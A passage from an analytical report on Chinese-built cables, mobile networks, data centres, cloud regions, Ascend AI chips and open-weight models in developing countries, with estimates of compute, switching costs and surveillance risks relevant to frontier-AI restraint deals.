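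China could have set a condition more easily before construction. Its National Development and Reform Commission issued an overseas investment certificate for PEACE in 2019, and could presumably have withheld approval until the landing countries accepted the condition. But the main line serves all of them, so refusing the whole project over one government's AI policy would have deprived the others of the cable too. A new branch or extension is a better inducement because China can offer it to one country at a time. In 2024, HMN Tech and the cable's owner were still considering an extension to South Africa.

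### How SeaMeWe-6 changed hands

SeaMeWe-6 follows much the same route as PEACE, running 19,200 kilometres from Singapore to Marseille, but it has many owners. HMN Tech bid $500 million to build it, roughly a third less than the first proposal from the American company SubCom. The consortium had been leaning towards HMN Tech, and three Chinese state carriers planned to invest.

The United States then changed the owners' minds. American embassies lobbied governments and warned of security risks, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted by the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. An American official told Reuters that HMN Tech could put surveillance equipment inside the cable, but offered no evidence. Light Reading's *US hardball drove Chinese vendor from huge cable project* describes a more practical threat, that Washington would ban American companies from buying capacity on the cable.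 American technology firms are among the biggest users of undersea bandwidth, so a cable they could not use might never earn back its cost. SubCom won the contract in February 2022.

China also used its own leverage. China Telecom and China Mobile, which were due to own 20 per cent between them, left because Beijing would not approve their taking part with SubCom as builder. The other owners and two newcomers, from Malaysia and Indonesia, took over the stakes, Asia Times reports, and the project continued, with China Unicom still involved. This shows that the Chinese state can pull large state companies out of a foreign project for political reasons, but that doing so may achieve little.

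The PEACE cable was much less exposed to this kind of pressure because it had a single Chinese owner and Chinese loans covered almost all of its cost. The owner could build it without persuading a group of foreign companies that American customers would use it.

### Market shares and the new rules

American and allied firms built more than 90 per cent of the world's undersea cable infrastructure. The established builders are SubCom, NEC of Japan and Alcatel Submarine Networks of France. By CAICT's own account, American, Japanese and French contractors built most of the cables that land in China. HMN Tech's share of the total is 7 per cent, or about 100,000 kilometres. It built nearly one in five new cables between 2020 and 2024, but Chilukuri and Scanlon cite a TeleGeography projection that its share may fall to 5 per cent.

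Most governments that want a cable can therefore buy one elsewhere, and China's contribution is a lower price or a route that other investors would not pay for. An industry executive told Nikkei that Huawei had offered "almost free projects at the beginning", especially in developing countries.

The United States has tightened its rules on undersea cables twice since 2025. In August 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses cables that land in the country, adopted the first major revision of its rules in 25 years. The FCC now presumes that it should refuse certain applications from companies controlled by a "foreign adversary", a group that includes China (FCC, *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment*, 2026). The last of these rules took effect on 8 July 2026 (FCC, *Office of International Affairs Provides Filing Instructions for New Submarine Cable Rules*, 2026).

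In June 2026 the FCC (2026) adopted a second order, which requires licences for the owners and operators of terminal equipment and lets trusted applicants skip a security review. *The new geopolitics of undersea data cables* (Specht, 2026) reports that the order also bars Chinese equipment. The draft order's conditions for skipping the review included having no financing from a foreign adversary and no connection to its cables. These rules do not apply to a cable between Kenya and France, but an operator that hopes to extend its system to the United States has a reason to keep Chinese loans and equipment out from the start.

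Beijing demanded that Washington withdraw the June measures. A month later, responding to American concerns about Chinese cable-laying in the Pacific, a foreign ministry spokesman said that politicising cables would undermine market rules and threaten global connectivity, according to Xinhua's *China rechaza politización del tema de cables submarinos* (2026). China itself requires companies to have a licence to build or land an international cable there, and it regulates cable-laying in waters under its jurisdiction separately. Some of the detailed measures date from 1992 and 2004, and in March 2025 CAICT reported that ministries were revising the rules and the approval process.

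### Why Huawei's position in mobile networks lasts

Chinese suppliers are far stronger on land. By 2021 Huawei had built around 70 per cent of Africa's 4G networks and half of its 3G networks, according to Thibaut. The 70 per cent figure is five years old, excludes ZTE, and measures networks built rather than users or equipment now in service. Worldwide, Chilukuri and Scanlon give Huawei 31 per cent of the telecom equipment market and ZTE 11 per cent, against 15 per cent for Nokia and 13 per cent for Ericsson. China's huge home market inflates the Chinese figures.

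A mobile network has base stations, which exchange radio signals with phones, and a core, which identifies subscribers and directs their calls and data. Operators rarely replace the whole network when a new generation arrives. Many launched 5G by adding new radios to existing masts and connecting them to the 4G core. The old and new equipment had to work together constantly, which is easiest when both come from the same supplier.

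A Huawei customer moving to 5G might therefore need some new radios and a software upgrade. Ericsson would have to make its radios work with Huawei's older equipment, or persuade the customer to replace that equipment early. The customer's engineers would also have to learn a new management system. Chilukuri and Scanlon estimate that choosing a supplier can tie a country to that company for a decade or more, and they expect 6G, due in the early 2030s, to build on existing networks too.

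The United States has promoted a technical remedy called Open RAN, which standardises the connections between parts of a network so that an operator can mix suppliers. Such a network is harder to integrate than a single-supplier network and can perform worse, and in July 2025 Congress took back $850 million of the $1.5 billion it had set aside for Open RAN. As of 2025 only 17 countries had fully excluded Huawei or ZTE from their 5G networks, and many governments that imposed bans exempted existing contracts.

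Even so, local operators usually run the networks Huawei sells, and many of them have links to the state. If Beijing told Huawei to punish a customer, the company could withhold spare parts and software updates, but the network would get worse over months, whereas a cable's owner can stop its traffic at once.

### What cables and networks do for AI

With a cable and a mobile network, people can use AI models that run in other countries. A thousand-word answer takes up only about 6 kilobytes, so the PEACE cable, at its full capacity of 192 terabits per second, could carry four billion of them every second. APNIC gives a delay of 89 milliseconds between Karachi and Marseille, which a user waiting for a model to write a page would hardly notice.

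A cable can also deliver the model itself if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. A model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each is a 2-terabyte file, which a connection of 100 gigabits per second would transfer in under three minutes. A ministry with suitable machines could then keep using the model even if someone cut the cable.

An undersea cable does not supply the chips or electricity needed to train a frontier model, and the PEACE cable has not brought Kenya noticeably closer to training one.

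Offering a cable in return for restraint is awkward if the country has land and cheap power, because the cable would make it a better site for the data-centre projects it had promised to turn away. *Seabed Lines of Communication* reports that American technology companies choose cable landing points to suit their data centres, and that AI is increasing demand for long-distance capacity.

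## What Chinese-built data centres, cloud services, chips and models provide

Cables and mobile networks let people use AI that runs in another country. Many governments also want computing within their borders. Officials and salespeople tend to call anything that provides it "AI infrastructure", a term that may refer to any of four different things.

A government data centre is a secure building full of ordinary servers where ministries keep their records. A cloud region is a group of data centres that a company uses to rent out computing to any paying customer. An AI cluster is a large number of specialised chips connected to work on one model together. A packaged system is a small set of such chips that a supplier installs on the customer's premises with the models already loaded.

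| | Usual owner | Usual operator | What it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government data centre | The state | A state IT agency, with help from the supplier | Records, payrolls, email and websites |
| Cloud region | The cloud company, sometimes with a local partner | The cloud company | Whatever customers rent, including AI if the region has AI chips |
| AI cluster | A government, telecom operator or private company | The owner or a specialist firm | Finished models, and training on a scale that depends on the number of chips |
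| Packaged system | The ministry or firm that buys it | The buyer's staff or a local contractor | The models that come with it, and others the buyer downloads |

Of the things China could provide, only a very large computing cluster, either standalone or part of a cloud region, could train a frontier model. China could therefore offer a partner any of the others without bringing it closer to the frontier.

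### Senegal and Kenya: buildings for government records

Senegal opened its national data centre at Diamniadio, a new town near Dakar, in June 2021. Huawei built and equipped it, and a state IT agency took charge of running it. Data Center Map's directory entry *Diamniadio National Datacenter* lists that agency's successor, Sénégal Numérique, as the operator.

The centre cost 46 billion CFA francs ($79 million), which came from a Chinese government loan, according to the South China Morning Post. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics gives the same sum in francs but converts it to $18.2 million. *Huawei helping or hindering African countries secure their data sovereignty* (Bagwandeen, 2025) repeats the lower figure, which is almost certainly a mistake, because 46 billion francs were worth roughly $80 million at the time.

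The loan was about twice as large because it also paid for other things. AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.05 billion government concessional loan for Phase 1* puts it at about $160 million in 2023 dollars, alongside a Chinese grant of 200 million renminbi. Both funded Smart Senegal, a programme that also included urban security systems, equipment for schools and universities, public Wi-Fi and the landing of an undersea cable.

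Boston University's database records a separate $148 million loan for Diamniadio in 2021, which AidData has been unable to confirm. Senegal's finance ministry lists a $150 million loan for Smart Senegal, dated August 2018, so the databases may have recorded one loan under different years. If they did, Chinese lending for digital projects in Africa in 2021 and 2022 came to $119 million, less than half the total in Boston University's list.

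The Diamniadio data centre is small, having opened with 500 square metres of hosting space and 1,000 terabytes of storage, which would fit on 50 hard disks of 20 terabytes each. That is plenty for tax files and civil registers. Macky Sall, then president, ordered the government to move all its data there from servers abroad and said state companies such as the electricity utility would follow. It is unclear how much of the data has moved since.

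In March 2026 Senegal received a second system, a national cloud that runs on Apsara Stack, Alibaba's software for building a cloud on a customer's own site. *Senegal Launches National Cloud Infrastructure to Power 2026 Summer Youth Olympics* (Onyeagoro, 2026) reports that the cloud's first use was to run applications for the Youth Olympics in Dakar, and that the government wants to open it to ministries and private firms. Alibaba also plans to train 200 cloud engineers as part of the arrangement. It is not clear whether the servers are at Diamniadio.

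Kenya's national cloud facility, supplied by Huawei, is at Konza, a technology city that the government is developing outside Nairobi. Kenya borrowed $200 million from China Exim Bank for a wider package that included the data centre, but Chilukuri and Scanlon's case study of Kenya gives no separate price for the centre and no figures for its capacity or use. Demand from ministries ought to be rising, since a 2024 policy requires all public bodies to choose cloud-based systems when they invest in IT. But Chilukuri and Scanlon treat that policy as an opening for American cloud companies, which suggests that ministries can use other providers.

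For AI hardware, Kenya has a separate project, an "AI factory" by the African technology company Cassava with Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the AI chip market.

According to Bagwandeen, Huawei has built or is building similar centres in at least eight other African countries, including Nigeria, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. Governments value the physical custody of their own records that such a centre gives them, and Senegalese officials described it as a matter of sovereignty. But these centres have very little to do with frontier AI, so a government that accepted one in exchange for restraint would give up the option of developing frontier AI for something that could never have helped it do so.

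### Cloud regions: rented computing that China's companies own

In a cloud region, the Chinese company owns the servers and decides what to install. A bank in Jakarta rents as much computing as it needs, pays by use and keeps its data in the country if the law requires it. The host government can license, tax and regulate the company, but it cannot tell the company to add AI chips.

Chilukuri and Scanlon map the regions in the four countries they studied, apparently including some that were still at the planning stage.

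| Country | Chinese companies with cloud regions | American companies with cloud regions |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Brazil | Huawei, Tencent | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Saudi Arabia | Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Kenya | None | Microsoft, Oracle |

Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, had more than 60 per cent of the worldwide cloud market in 2024, while Alibaba and Tencent together had 6 per cent. These figures include home markets, and Chinese providers do most of their business in China, so their share elsewhere is almost certainly smaller. The 6 per cent figure excludes Huawei.

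In Southeast Asia, by contrast, Chilukuri and Scanlon write that Chinese companies have most of the active cloud regions in Indonesia and Singapore and all of those in Thailand and the Philippines. This is hard to reconcile with their own map, which shows four American companies and three Chinese ones with regions in Indonesia. They may have counted before some American regions opened. Counting regions is also a crude measure, because one region can have many times as many servers as another.

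Chinese companies go to places that American ones have neglected, such as Nigeria, Mexico and the smaller cities of larger markets. They are also still expanding in Southeast Asia. Tanner reports that Tencent Cloud is preparing to launch its first cloud region in Malaysia (*Tencent Cloud gearing up to launch first cloud region in Malaysia*).

Huawei's region in São Paulo shows how the cloud business differs from the project at Diamniadio. Chilukuri and Scanlon list China Exim Bank as Huawei's partner at Konza but list no outside partner in São Paulo, so Huawei presumably paid for that region itself. Brazilian customers can also choose Tencent or one of five American providers.

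In June 2026 Mark Chen, who runs Huawei's cloud business in Latin America, said the company was studying whether to use its newest AI chips in its services there. He declined to give a date and said the chips were still in the early stages of deployment in China (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

A cloud region like Huawei's in São Paulo would not work as an inducement, because Huawei went there for the market. An extra region in a poor country with few customers might work, if Beijing could persuade Huawei to build it.

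### How Huawei's Ascend chips compare

Huawei's Ascend line is China's main alternative to Nvidia's chips. Chip designers measure speed in operations per second, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. One petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. A chip works faster but less precisely when it stores each number in fewer bits, so a fair comparison between chips has to use the same number of bits for each.

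The research group Epoch AI compares Huawei's two chips of 2026 with Nvidia's B300. The prices are rough, and Huawei's is an assumption.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed with 4-bit numbers | 2 petaflops | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops |
| Speed of reading from memory | 1.6 terabytes a second | 4 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second |
| Price | – | About $20,000 | About $40,000 |

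The 950DT reaches 1 petaflop with 8-bit numbers, about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. By that measure, Huawei is four years behind. Its next chip, the Ascend 960, should go on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But Nvidia's chips are improving faster, and Epoch expects the gap per chip to widen to about 17.5 times that year.

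Huawei's chips compare better at running finished models. A model first processes the user's question, which takes a great deal of arithmetic. It then generates the answer piece by piece, and the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each piece, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Huawei designed the 950PR, which has slower and more plentiful memory, for processing questions, and the 950DT for work such as generating answers. The 950DT may match the B300 in memory speed per dollar.

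Huawei also compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of them across 16 racks, whereas Nvidia's standard unit has 72. But Huawei's software is much less mature, so its customers probably get a smaller fraction of the advertised speed.

Supply is a bigger problem than design. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips for Nvidia. Each Nvidia chip is also far more powerful, so Huawei's output comes to less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in total computing capacity.

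The scarcest component is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese factories have only begun to make it in quantity, and Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign supplies. American export controls also keep the most advanced manufacturing machines out of China. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes the processors, gets fewer usable ones from each silicon wafer than its Taiwanese rival TSMC. JP Morgan estimates, cited by Tom's Hardware, that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three at TSMC for similar technology.

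Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek want these chips too, so every Ascend exported is one that a Chinese developer does without. But a small cluster of a thousand chips would take less than 0.1 per cent of a year's production and cost $20 million at Epoch's assumed price. China could equip thirty partner countries on that scale with only 2 per cent of the year's chips.

### Ascend exports: many talks, few sales

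Very few Chinese AI chips are publicly known to have gone abroad. In mid-2025 Huawei was offering customers in the Gulf and Thailand its older 910B chips and keeping the better 910C for companies in China.

The best-known attempt at a sale was in Malaysia. On 19 May 2025 the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced in a speech that Malaysia would be the first country to switch on Huawei's Ascend servers "at national scale". It would deploy 3,000 units by 2026, and DeepSeek would supply a model. The government distanced itself from the statement the next day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Downplays Huawei Deal as US Checks China’s AI Reach* (2025). Huawei denied having sold Ascend chips to the Malaysian government, and by October 2025 Chilukuri and Scanlon judged that the project had all but stalled.

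The plan still illustrates the packaged system. Skyvast, a Malaysian company, was to operate it, running DeepSeek's models inside the country on servers with eight Ascend chips each, according to TrendForce (2025). Skyvast intended to reach 3,000 chips together with Leadyo, a Chinese chip-testing firm. Teo argued that the system would free Malaysia from having to rely on overseas clouds. It would have had a local owner and operator but used Chinese chips and models.

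Malaysia came back to the idea in 2026. In September Bloomberg reported that the government was leaning towards Huawei for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to gain more control over national data (republished by Deccan Chronicle as *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). According to Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026), this would be the first known case of a foreign government choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones, and Huawei was offering steep discounts during a worldwide memory shortage. Malaysia had not yet signed anything, and Wang (2026) notes in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that the number of chips was unclear.

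The 910C, the chip under discussion, carries two risks for a buyer. The first is that using it could break American export rules anywhere in the world, as the US government warned in 2025. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, points out that no government has yet tested that warning by openly defying it. The second risk is supply. The 910C has depended on processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch projects that Huawei will use up its stock of those parts in 2026, so Malaysia might have to use a different chip if it expands later.

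Huawei has also been exploring a sale in Egypt, where it faces competing bids. So China has hardly managed to sell its most relevant inducement, a cluster of Chinese AI chips on a partner's territory, even at a discount and with no promise about AI attached. Some governments may want the chips badly enough to promise something for them, but none has yet shown that it does.

### A thousand chips for ninety days

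Suppose China supplied a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 950DT chips, and the government used all of it to train one model for 90 days. The total computation is the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the utilisation (the share of that speed achieved in practice), times the training time in seconds.

Each chip does 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. Assuming 40 per cent utilisation is fairly generous given the state of Huawei's software. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds.

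1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most of any training run Epoch has estimated. The cluster is about 160 times too small for a run of that size.

The true shortfall is probably bigger. At 30 per cent utilisation, it would be a factor of more than 210. If the developers needed 16-bit numbers for accuracy, which chips typically process at half the speed, it would be a factor of 320 at the original utilisation. Grok 4 is also no longer new. Companies have published little about their later runs, but Epoch finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from Grok 4's release in July 2025 until the end of 2026, a frontier run would take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations by then, and the cluster would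 fall short by a factor of roughly 1,500.

A frontier developer also needs far more compute than the final training run uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only a tenth of it went on the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments and other research. A latecomer could skip some, but not all, of this research by copying what others had learned.

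A government would need about 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips to match Grok 4 in 90 days. That is half the number Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, and at $20,000 each they would cost $3.2 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. Malaysia's 3,000 units would have been less than a fiftieth of the number needed, even if they were as fast as the 950DT. If Malaysia spent its entire $494 million on 950DTs, it would get about 25,000, less than a sixth of the number needed to match a model from 2025.

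The same thousand chips would serve the government much better if it only wanted to use AI. The trillion-parameter model from the discussion of cables takes up 2 terabytes. A 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory, so two eight-chip servers could hold the model with some room to spare. The cluster could run about 60 copies at once.

The cluster could also adapt a model to local needs. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token (a word or part of a word) for each parameter in use. Large models often use only some of their parameters at a time. Further training a model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time on 10 billion tokens of, say, Lao or Swahili text would take 3 × 10²¹ operations, which the cluster could complete in a little over two hours.

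Given enough time, the government could even train a fairly capable model from scratch. In a year, the cluster would perform 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, within the range Epoch AI estimates for training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models of 2024.

These numbers make it easier for China to offer compute in exchange for restraint. China could give a partner enough compute to serve its ministries and develop models in its own languages, and the partner still could not use that compute to break its promise.

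### Hosting frontier work without owning it

Frontier training can happen in a country whose government owns no chips. A company can rent chips in a private data centre there, send in its data over a cable and take the trained model home as a file. Chinese companies have good reason to do this, because American export controls limit the Nvidia chips they can buy for use in China, Huawei cannot make enough replacements, and data centres in Southeast Asia have the Nvidia hardware.

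Malaysia is at the centre of this business, and the evidence about it is contested. In November 2026 a media report claimed that the data-centre arm of YTL Power International, a Malaysian utility, had helped Chinese customers get access to Nvidia chips. YTL denied it (Tanner, *YTL denies report that its data centre gave China access to Nvidia*). Even if the report is right, access to the chips does not establish that a Chinese company trained a leading model there, since customers rent the same chips to run finished models or do smaller experiments.

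YTL's 500-megawatt data centre park in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, is large enough to train a frontier model. YTL has been working with Nvidia since 2023 on an AI data centre there. If an H100 uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including networking and cooling, 500 megawatts could power about 330,000 of them. Running for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations, four times as many as were needed to train Grok 4. YTL is unlikely to fill the entire park with AI chips and let one customer use them all, but a customer using a quarter of the park could still match Grok 4's training compute.

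ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has a data-centre project with the Brazilian energy company Casa dos Ventos in the state of Ceará. ByteDance could use such a site to serve TikTok's users, run AI models or train them, and an outsider could not easily tell which by looking at the building.

A promise not to host frontier AI would cost Malaysian landlords such as YTL some of their largest potential customers.

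A pledge that applied to every developer would also hurt China, by shutting its companies out of data centres that they need because of the shortage at home. As long as Huawei makes less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia, Beijing has a strong reason either not to ask Malaysia for such a pledge or to ask for one that exempts Chinese tenants. China would have more interest in a pledge without exemptions in countries where its own companies have no plans to train models, but those countries may have little frontier work to turn away.

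### Chinese models that anyone can download

Models are easier for a partner to get than data centres, cloud services or chips. Several of China's leading AI companies release open-weight models, which anyone, including Huawei and Skyvast, can install without building their own. A ministry can retrain these models on its own documents. The Malaysian package was to include DeepSeek's models.

The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its parameters on 4 November. A month later, the model ranked first among open-weight models on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka noted in an essay on how far behind such models are.

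The best open-weight models trail the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer or its partners, by a matter of months. An October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the gap at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills. The best open-weight model in that comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Cyber skills are a narrow and somewhat unreliable measure of a model's general ability, because a developer may limit them on purpose. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. A model can therefore trail further in hacking than in translation or programming.

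A lag of half a year reduces what a government would give up by accepting restraint. Even without any hope of training a frontier model, it could run a model close to what the leading developers were selling six months earlier, and pay only for the chips and electricity. It would lose the industry, jobs and prestige of hosting frontier work, but not much of AI's day-to-day usefulness.

The same openness makes the models useless as an inducement. Laos can already download them without promising anything about frontier AI, so China cannot offer them as a reward. A ministry could even run Kimi K3.1 Pro on Nvidia chips in an American company's data centre and buy nothing from China.

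## How dependence on Chinese suppliers forms and what limits it

A ministry can download a Chinese AI model and delete it a week later at almost no cost. Leaving a Chinese-built national cloud is much harder, because the government has to move its records, adapt its software and retrain its staff. The switching cost, which is what a customer must spend or lose to replace a supplier, largely determines whether a government can afford to leave.

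### When a government would switch

A government that cares only about money should change supplier if

s × T > C

Here s is the yearly saving from the new supplier, T is the number of years the government will use the new system, and C is the switching cost. Lock-in occurs when the total saving is smaller than C, so the government stays with its old supplier despite having a better offer.

In a hypothetical case, a government runs 200 applications on a national cloud and pays its Chinese supplier $20 million a year. A rival offers the same service for $16 million a year, which would save the government $32 million over eight years. Switching would cost $10 million in payments to the old supplier during a six-month move, plus another $10 million to adapt the applications at $50,000 each. The saving exceeds the switching cost by $12 million, so the government should switch.

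The simple rule makes leaving look better than it is, because the costs come at the start and the savings arrive over years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the $32 million in savings is worth $25.9 million today. At 9 per cent it is worth $22.1 million, barely more than the cost of the move. A poor government that borrows at high rates therefore has less reason to leave than a rich one with the same contract.

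Often no rival makes a better offer. Thibaut reports that Chinese cloud services in Southeast Asia commonly have list prices 20 to 40 per cent below those of American ones. El Kadi (2025), in *Local Agency Is Shaping China's Digital Footprint in the Gulf*, cites estimates that Chinese digital technology overall costs about 30 per cent less than its rivals'. At such prices s is negative, and the government stays because it has a good deal. It would learn how dependent it is only if the supplier raised its prices or Beijing made a demand.

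### How layers add up

Suppose the government also buys other parts of its technology stack from the same Chinese supplier. The table continues the invented example.

| What the government has from the Chinese supplier | What leaving adds | Added cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Six months of double payment, and adapting 200 applications | $20 million | $20 million |
| Trained staff | Retraining 200 engineers at $20,000 each | $4 million | $24 million |
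| Management software | New systems for logins, backups and security | $6 million | $30 million |
| AI chips | Replacing 500 chips early at $20,000 each | $10 million | $40 million |
| Network | Replacing the equipment that connects ministries | $20 million | $60 million |

With the first three layers, the undiscounted saving of $32 million still just covers the cost of leaving. Once the government adds the chips, it is better off staying. With all five layers, the supplier could charge up to $7.5 million a year more than its rival for eight years without giving the government a financial reason to leave.

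The figures are invented, but they illustrate Thibaut's point that every added layer makes leaving harder. A police camera system on the same network, for instance, also has to keep working during a move. Ministries also depend on one another, so a tax office that checks identities against a register on the old cloud cannot easily leave by itself.

Staffing is the source of dependence that buyers most easily overlook. Thibaut cites Tanzania's Chinese-financed broadband backbone, where local firms did mostly low-value work and the country was left with gaps in its ability to run the network. Training can fill such gaps, but it can also tie staff to the supplier's products. El Kadi reports that Alibaba expected its training resources to benefit more than 55,000 people in the Middle East and Africa over three years. Engineers can use a general knowledge of databases anywhere, but familiarity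 with Alibaba's own tools is worth much less on another company's cloud.

The running total includes every layer, but a country can often combine layers from different suppliers. Brazil has several American cloud regions, and an American cloud works well over a Huawei network. The network's $20 million belongs in the total only if the supplier has built the systems so that one will not work without the other. Thibaut explains why suppliers would want this but does not measure how often they achieve it.

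Hardware also wears out. If the 500 chips need replacing after five years anyway, their $10 million price no longer counts as a cost of switching then. Leaving is therefore cheapest when a government's equipment is due for renewal, and a sensible supplier would offer it a discount to stay at that time.

### What removing Huawei equipment cost the United States

The United States has paid small telecom companies to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, which provides a large-scale measure of the cost of switching suppliers. The companies first estimated the cost at just over $1.8 billion, according to Engadget's *FCC estimates it'll cost carriers $1.8 billion to replace Huawei, ZTE hardware*. They later asked for about $5.6 billion, according to Engadget's *US carriers ask the FCC for $5.6 billion*, and the FCC approved $4.98 billion. Congress had widened eligibility in the meantime, so low early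 estimates were not the only reason for the increase.

Congress initially provided only $1.9 billion, and carriers received about 39.5 per cent of their approved costs until the FCC borrowed the remaining $3.08 billion in 2025. The FCC has since repaid the loan with proceeds from a spectrum auction (Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026)).

Progress has been slow even with the money in place. By mid-June 2026, six years after the programme became law, carriers had certified 53 of 126 projects as complete, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). That was up from 13 in the December 2025 report, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). About 35 per cent of the carriers that filed updates had trouble getting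 replacement equipment, and about 15 per cent were short of workers. In August a congressional investigation found that Chinese telecom firms still had a presence in American networks (DiMolfetta (2026), in *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks*).

*FCC faces long road in stripping Chinese tech from US telecom networks*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, cites an FCC estimate of at least 24,000 pieces of Huawei and ZTE equipment at more than 8,000 locations. Dividing $4.98 billion by 8,000 gives a rough cost of $620,000 per location. Costs vary widely between carriers. *With U.S. Restrictions on Huawei and ZTE, Where Will Rural America Turn?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an early estimate of $410 million for a carrier with 100,000 subscribers, or $4,100 per subscriber, while a small Alabama company expected to pay $7 million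 to $13 million. These estimates may be high, because carriers hoping for reimbursement had no incentive to underestimate.

American wages are high and rural sites there are far apart, so replacing equipment would probably cost less in other countries. But even at a third of the American cost, an African operator with 5,000 sites would need about $1 billion, five times what Kenya borrowed for the package that included its national data centre. Part of that would pay for an upgrade, since the operator would get new equipment. The operator could also spread the work over a normal replacement cycle, which the American carriers could not do.

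Under the rule above, few of these carriers would have switched on their own, because switching would have saved them little or nothing. They switched because Washington wanted the equipment removed and paid to remove it. An outsider who covers C can therefore end a lock-in that the customer would not end alone.

### Watching traffic and denying access

Switching costs explain why a customer stays with a supplier, but not what the supplier's government can do to that customer. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes two kinds of power that states get from economic networks. The "panopticon effect" is the ability to collect information that passes through a network's hubs, and the "chokepoint effect" is the ability to cut others off from those hubs.

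A state can use a network hub to monitor other countries or cut them off only if it has legal or physical control over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the necessary orders. Farrell and Newman find that the United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international transfers. On the internet, the United States could monitor traffic but had no domestic institutions that would let it demand that other countries be excluded.

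The administrators of a data centre run by a Chinese company could see which ministries connect, when, and how much data they send. Encryption protects stored files if the client government keeps the keys, but a server normally has to decrypt data to work on it, so whoever controls the running machine may be able to read it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, which meets the institutional part of Farrell and Newman's test.

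A supplier's power to deny access depends on who owns and operates the machines. A Chinese cloud company could close a customer's account within minutes. At Senegal's Diamniadio data centre, a state agency runs the servers, so Huawei could only withhold parts and support, as it could with a mobile network. The agency would have time to move its most important records.

Farrell and Newman's argument applies only loosely to such a centre. They distinguish power over a network from ordinary dependence between two countries, which arises when one country has no substitute for something it buys from the other. Controlling a hub gives power because many people in many countries cannot avoid using it. Diamniadio serves Senegal, so control over it would give China leverage over Senegal only. A cloud company with data centres in dozens of countries is closer to a hub, but the cloud companies hardest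 to avoid are American.

### The African Union allegation

The best-known accusation that China spied through a building's computer systems concerns the African Union (AU) headquarters in Addis Ababa. China paid for the $200 million complex, which opened in 2012. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde, citing anonymous AU sources, reported that the building's servers had sent large amounts of data to Shanghai between midnight and 2 a.m. every night for five years. A computer scientist at the AU had noticed the traffic in January 2017.

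The African Union then bought new servers and turned down a Chinese offer to configure them, according to New America's *What's the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (2019). Security experts also found microphones in desks and walls. The Financial Times independently confirmed the hack a few days after Le Monde reported it.

China's ambassador to the AU, Kuang Weilin, called the report that China had spied on the AU "preposterous and absurd". Ethiopia's prime minister, Hailemariam Desalegn, said he did not believe it and that there was nothing to spy on (DW, *China calls AU spying report 'preposterous'*, 2018). The AU's new chairman said he did not think spying was a Chinese speciality, though he wished Africans had built the headquarters themselves. These denials carry limited weight because Kuang represented the accused government and African leaders had a relationship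 with China to protect.

Huawei, which supplied most of the computer systems, later denied that any leak had come from its technology. A spokesperson said its data-centre facilities at the AU had no storage or data-transfer functions. That is hard to reconcile with Huawei's own website, which New America quotes as describing a system that put all the AU's "computing and storage resources" in its central data centre.

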